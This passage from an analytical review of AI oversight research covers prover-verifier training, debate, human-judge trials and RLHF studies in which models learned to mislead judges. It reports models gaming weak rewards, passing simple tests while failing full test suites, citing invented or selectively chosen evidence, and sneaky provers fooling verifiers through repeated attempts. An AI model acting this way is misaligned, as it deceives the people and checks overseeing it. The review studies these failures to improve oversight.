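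A stronger pair did better but was far from sound. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 37% of GPT-5.5's wrong first answers unchanged, even though GPT-5.5 was not trying to deceive it. Of the answers Gemini accepted, 41% were wrong.

Measuring the gap between accepted and other answers requires knowing which answers are correct, as Zhang and colleagues note. Users without ground truth therefore can't tell from a shrinking gap that a verifier can't judge the questions reliably, although Sedoc and colleagues argue that they can. From the verdicts alone, a user would have seen that Haiku accepted only 31% of the answers on Humanity's Last Exam, which looks like the behaviour of a strict verifier.

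### Fifty attempts at one judge

In the deception tests, Sonnet had one attempt at each question. A prover that can try repeatedly and keep its best attempt is much more likely to fool the judge. If each attempt has a 6% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or about 95%. Even with a 3.5% chance per attempt, the lower end of the interval, it is 83%.

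This calculation assumes that every question carries the same risk. If Haiku instead always accepted the wrong answer on 6% of questions and never did on the others, the average would still be 6%, but 50 attempts would be no more likely to succeed than one. If half the questions carried no risk and the other half carried a 12% risk per attempt, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed on about half of all questions.

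An average of 6% is therefore compatible with any success rate from 6% to 95%. Narrowing that range would require running the same questions many times, but Zhang and colleagues ran each question once under each set of instructions.

Sedoc and colleagues tested a version in which the prover could try again after a rejection, with a summary of its earlier failures. The summary can help an honest prover correct its mistakes, but it could also help a deceptive one learn what the verifier catches. Sedoc and colleagues also propose restarting the exchange until the verifier accepts, though they acknowledge this would make its acceptance look more reliable than it is.

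Mathematical guarantees can weaken in the same way. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the chance of accepting a false claim during a single review, but caution that it doesn't control errors over repeated reviews. If the limit is 5% per review, the chance that at least one of 50 independent reviews accepts a false claim could reach 92%. Keeping that chance to 5% would require a limit of about 0.1% per review.

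Checking each proof more times catches more flaws, but a large search can offset this by giving flawed proofs more chances to pass. Suppose each of DeepSeekMath-V2's 64 checks independently has a 10% chance of catching a certain flaw. A proof with that flaw would pass all 64 about 0.12% of the time. The search can produce as many as 8,256 proofs of one theorem. If all of them had such a flaw, about ten would pass, and the search needs only one. The experts' grades suggest that the verifier catches most flaws more reliably than this.

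### One advocate or two

A judge who hears only one advocate may never learn what that advocate left out. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to point out the omission. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two models argue for different answers in front of a judge, and also ran a version in which the debaters swapped answers.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) also compared debate with a single advocate. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of these early experiments, judges were more accurate with debate than with an advocate who had to defend a wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger single advocates and became less accurate as a result.

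The advantage of debate was larger when the debaters had evidence that the judge lacked. In some early experiments, the debaters could quote from a passage that the judge couldn't see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that later work on mathematics, coding and logic found smaller gains over a single advocate.

It also warns that assigning answers can make a single advocate look artificially unhelpful. A judge that believes whatever it hears will be right 50% of the time if the advocate has to defend a wrong answer half the time, but 90% of the time if the advocate picks its own answer and is right 90% of the time. Letting the advocate choose is the fairer comparison for people who ask an honest model for help, but assigning answers tells us more about an untrusted prover, because the relevant case is an advocate that defends wrong answers.

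Later experiments had mixed results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that all five types of judge were more accurate with debate than with a single advocate, by as much as 19 percentage points. The most accurate judges were language models given a persona, which were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared judges' accuracy before and after a debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.40% (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95% (p = 0.068). These are two of more than 40 experiments with language models. Even if debate had no effect, we would expect about two in 40 to fall below p = 0.05 by chance, so neither result is strong evidence alone.

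Debate could make a judge worse because one debater defends a wrong answer on every question, including those the judge would have got right alone. If a judge would be right on 85% of questions alone, debate can correct its verdict on at most 15% of them but could mislead it on any of the other 85%. Debate helps such a judge only if the judge can more easily recognise the honest side's arguments as sound, and obfuscated arguments can prevent that.

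## Experiments with human judges

Checkability training changes the prover and the verifier, but not the people who will read the prover's solutions. These readers benefit if the helpful prover's solutions become easier to judge, but they may also be worse off, because a sneaky prover that gets past a better verifier may be making errors that people miss too. Kirchner and colleagues studied the helpful prover's solutions in a large trial and the sneaky prover's solutions in a small pilot, and the evidence from the pilot is much weaker.

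### Forty-five seconds per solution

In the main trial, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements. A judge saw a grade-school problem with one solution and had 45 seconds to mark the solution true or false, without scratch paper, a calculator or the internet. Kirchner and colleagues paid the judges for completing the work and didn't tell them whether they had judged correctly. They also limited each person to four hours, so that practice and fatigue would have little effect.

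The solutions came from the prover before any of this training, from the helpful prover at the end of each round, and from the model trained only for correctness, after 3,000 and 7,000 steps. Kirchner and colleagues took at most one correct and one incorrect solution per problem from each, and left out problems that had only correct or only incorrect solutions. Each judge saw a balance of correct and incorrect solutions, so always answering "true" would be right about half the time. Kirchner and colleagues excluded the four judges who did no better than chance.

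One sample task gives the weights of a frog and four other animals relative to one another and asks what they weigh together in a container. The problem and its solution total well over 200 words, including a long chain of additions. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a judge could not read them once in the 45 seconds allowed. Kirchner and colleagues told the judges that the time limit was deliberately short and asked them to guess if they ran out of time.

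The main trial contained no solutions from the sneaky prover. The incorrect solutions were the helpful prover's mistakes, so the trial measured how well people can tell that prover's correct work from its errors, not how well they resist deception.

### Legibility lost and recovered

Judges could reliably tell correct solutions from incorrect ones before the prover was trained for correctness alone. After that training, they became slower and less accurate, especially on problems the prover couldn't solve reliably. OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on the optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

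Some of the extra errors may come from the labels, which depended only on the final answer, but the judges had to assess the whole solution. If a judge rejected an unintelligible solution that reached the right number, as many of this model's late solutions did, the trial counted that as a mistake.

With the helpful prover, the judges' accuracy and speed improved over the rounds. By the end, they did about as well as they had on solutions from before training, while the prover solved substantially more problems. The early rounds must therefore have made solutions harder to judge, and the later rounds reversed this. The trial shows that a prover can become more accurate without its solutions becoming harder to check, but it doesn't show that training made them easier to check than they were at the start.

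It is also unclear whether the sneaky prover caused the recovery. Testing that would require repeating the rounds without a sneaky role. The closest comparison is training on the verifier's score alone, where judges' accuracy did not rise significantly over three rounds, but that result comes from the pilot. The mix of problems may also have changed between rounds, because the trial left out problems that the prover got right every time, and a more accurate prover has more of these.

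### Ten people and the sneaky prover

Kirchner and colleagues report in their abstract that people became less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. Their only evidence for this is the pilot, which they call "potentially flawed". The ten contractors had one minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month, so the researchers suspect that learning or fatigue affected the results.

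Practice should make people better at spotting errors, which would hide part of a real decline, while fatigue or boredom could produce a decline even if the solutions were equally hard in every round. The judges' accuracy was "comparatively high" overall, so even if the decline was real, the pilot doesn't show that the sneaky prover fooled people most of the time.

The decline is still plausible, since GPT-4 rated the reasoning around the flaw as sounder in later rounds. But a model's ratings can't replace the human evidence, because the pilot was meant to test whether people react as models do.

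The main trial's design suited this question, but adding sneaky solutions would have given a much better answer. Nobody seems to have published such a trial since. Kim and Lee, whose translator also has a sneaky role, list human evaluation as future work.

Even if the decline is real, people could still accept fewer wrong solutions overall, provided the verifier screens solutions first. Suppose people miss 10% of crude errors and 30% of subtle ones. Without a good verifier, 100 crude wrong solutions reach them and they accept 10. If a better verifier lets through only 20 wrong solutions, all subtle, they accept 6. If it lets through 50, they accept 15, which is worse than without it. Estimating the net effect requires both the verifier's error rate and the human error rate on the solutions it accepts, and the second can't be estimated from the pilot.

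### Judges who approved more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's outputs from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), without telling them which was which. Nobody had instructed the models to deceive. RLHF trains a model to score highly on an automatic reward that imitates human ratings.

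In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The judges were 35 native English speakers hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had the passage and three minutes to decide. Wen and colleagues trained the model with two reward models, one trained on ratings of arguments about such passages and the other on the general preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers.

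In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run tests. People in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests supplied with each problem.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
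|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific ratings | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed, so people's rising approval did not reflect better work. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. With task-specific ratings, the judges ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

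The error rate rose for between 71% and 90% of individual judges, depending on the setting, so a few gullible judges can't explain the results. Lack of effort can't explain them either, because the judges used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs after training than before (558 seconds against 540).

The judges' comments and tests show that, before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented or selectively chosen evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs became harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests that a judge wrote. In one case, a program passed all of the judge's tests but failed about 73% of the full set.

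Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people judge a sample of 160 questions. Approval of wrong outputs rose much less than it had with the imitation rewards. This seems to conflict with Kirchner and colleagues' finding that training for correctness alone made solutions harder to judge. The answer options may explain part of the difference. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, judges could say they were unsure, which counted as not approving, and they often did so because this model's explanations were unconvincing. Kirchner and colleagues' judges had to choose "true" or "false".

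### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that the model had little chance of learning to answer the reading task correctly. During reinforcement learning, the code cut the passages so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models never received the passages, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model learned to pick the same letter about 98% of the time.

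Chandna and colleagues then corrected the setup for the general reward model. They gave both the model and the reward model the full passage, replaced the old model with a newer Llama model that could handle long texts, and required the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

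The corrected run covers only one of the three settings, and no people judged its outputs. The model became more accurate, but its remaining wrong answers could still have become more persuasive. The programming task had a milder version of the flaw. About 30% of the problem descriptions were cut off, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these issues explained most of the effect on that task.

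In a reply printed with an online version of the critique, Wen and colleagues defend the flawed rewards as part of the design. They say they meant to simulate people who don't have time to check a long text, and that they neither told the model to deceive nor directly rewarded it for doing so. They add that truncation is common in popular training software. But their original paper presented the setup as standard practice and didn't mention the missing passages.

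The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, but it does not invalidate the human measurements. The flaw even makes the reading experiment more relevant to the study of provers and verifiers, because the prover was trained against a verifier with no access to the evidence. The prover learned to persuade, and it also persuaded people who had the evidence but too little time to read it.

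### Easier to check, or easier to accept

Later studies have tried to help people by changing how solutions are presented, without adversarial training. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) tested four ways of presenting a model's mathematical reasoning with 125 participants. Participants detected 73.5% of errors with ordinary step-by-step text, 80.6% with interactive text, 82.5% with an interactive program and 85.6% with an interactive graph. The 12-point gain from presentation alone suggests that judges can miss errors because of a solution's format as well as its argument. These interfaces were designed to help people follow ordinary model solutions, and a sneaky prover might learn to exploit the format too.

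*HoT* (2025) tested highlights that link a model's reasoning to the facts in the question. Across 240 cases, people decided almost 25% faster with highlights, taking about 47 seconds on average, and they judged correct answers more accurately. But the highlights also made them more likely to believe an answer was correct, whether or not it was. *HoT* argues that this tradeoff is worthwhile because models are right more often than wrong.

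That argument depends on who is writing the answers. Suppose highlights raise judges' acceptance of correct answers from 80% to 85% and of wrong answers from 30% to 45%. If 90% of answers are correct, their overall accuracy rises from 79% to 82%. If only half are correct, it falls from 75% to 70%. A prover trained to deceive can produce far more wrong answers than usual, so a feature that makes all answers more believable helps the prover. Studies of checkable justifications should therefore report accuracy on correct and incorrect answers separately.

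### Time, expertise and pay

These experiments need time limits because most adults, given a pencil and a few minutes, could solve a grade-school problem themselves and would not need the prover's justification. The 45-second limit creates a gap between judge and prover by denying judges the time to do arithmetic they know how to do. The results may not carry over to experts reading a research argument by a much stronger model, since they may not know how to check it even if they have weeks.

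A strict time limit also penalises long solutions. A judge who reads only the first two thirds of a solution will miss a single, randomly placed flaw a third of the time, however clear the writing is. The model trained for correctness alone wrote longer solutions as training went on, so some of its poor legibility in the trial may disappear when readers have more time.

The time limit was even tighter in the reading task of Wen and colleagues, where judges had three minutes for a 5,000-token passage that takes about 15 minutes to read. Even before RLHF, they were wrong more than 40% of the time, which is only slightly better than guessing. The instructions in *Confirmation bias* allow judges 20 minutes and web searches. They also include the statement that the AI is right most of the time, which is reasonable advice about an ordinary assistant but would help a prover trying to mislead the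 judges.

Wen and colleagues hired 45 judges for the reading task and kept 35, dropping those with very low accuracy, particularly people who agreed with the model blindly. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20, dropping those who cheated or tested carelessly. Ordinary users might therefore be easier to mislead than the results suggest. Specialists might be harder to mislead, but the study did not compare levels of skill, which they list as a limitation.

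Wen and colleagues paid judges more for being right, though the incentive for reading was modest. A correct decision earned $3 and any other decision earned $1.50, so guessing earned $2.25 on average. For programs, a judge earned $9 for being certain and right, $1 for being certain and wrong, and $2 for answering "unsure", so a judge who was guessing would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty. They deliberately discouraged "unsure" answers and warn against treating the stated confidence as a probability. Since the pay was the same before and after training, it can't easily explain why errors increased, but it could affect the overall error rate. The same applies to the completion pay in the trial by Kirchner and colleagues.

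### A small model in place of a person

Kirchner and colleagues used small verifiers partly because human judgements are expensive and partly because varying a model's size let them study the capability gap. They hoped that text a small model can check would also be easier for people to check, and were surprised by how well this seemed to work. The main trial supports this idea for a helpful prover, in one training setup, on school arithmetic.

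But people and small models probably miss different errors. Most adults would notice that the sneaky solution about firewood gave November 11 days, but without a calculator they could easily accept the 3.25 gallons in the one about paint. A verifier doesn't get tired or run out of time, but it may lack common knowledge that every human judge has. Training against a verifier removes the errors it can learn to detect, which may not be the ones people need help with.

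The difference may matter more on hard questions. *UQ* (2025) tested models on questions with no known answer and used an automated validator to select promising solutions. Solutions to 144 questions passed, and human reviewers checked those for 91 of them. Most were wrong, although reviewers accepted at least four from OpenAI's o3-pro. The validator's approval was therefore a poor substitute for an expert's. Researchers want a substitute because qualified reviewers are hard to find for such questions, as the 53 left unchecked show.

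A stand-in for human judges can be tested directly by comparing its verdicts with people's on the same items. Wen and colleagues found that their two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements of programs, close to the 0.63 between one person and another. True correctness correlated at only 0.49 with human judgements, so the crude reward predicted people's verdicts better than correctness did. The reward modelled human judgement well, including its weaknesses, and a prover trained against it learned to exploit those weaknesses.

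A verifier meant to protect people should therefore find the same arguments easy to follow as they do but reject the errors they overlook, so it should not aim to match their verdicts. The average accuracies in the main trial can't show whether the small verifiers did both. An experiment to test this would have to show people wrong solutions that the verifier rejects as well as wrong solutions it accepts, and count how many of each they believe.
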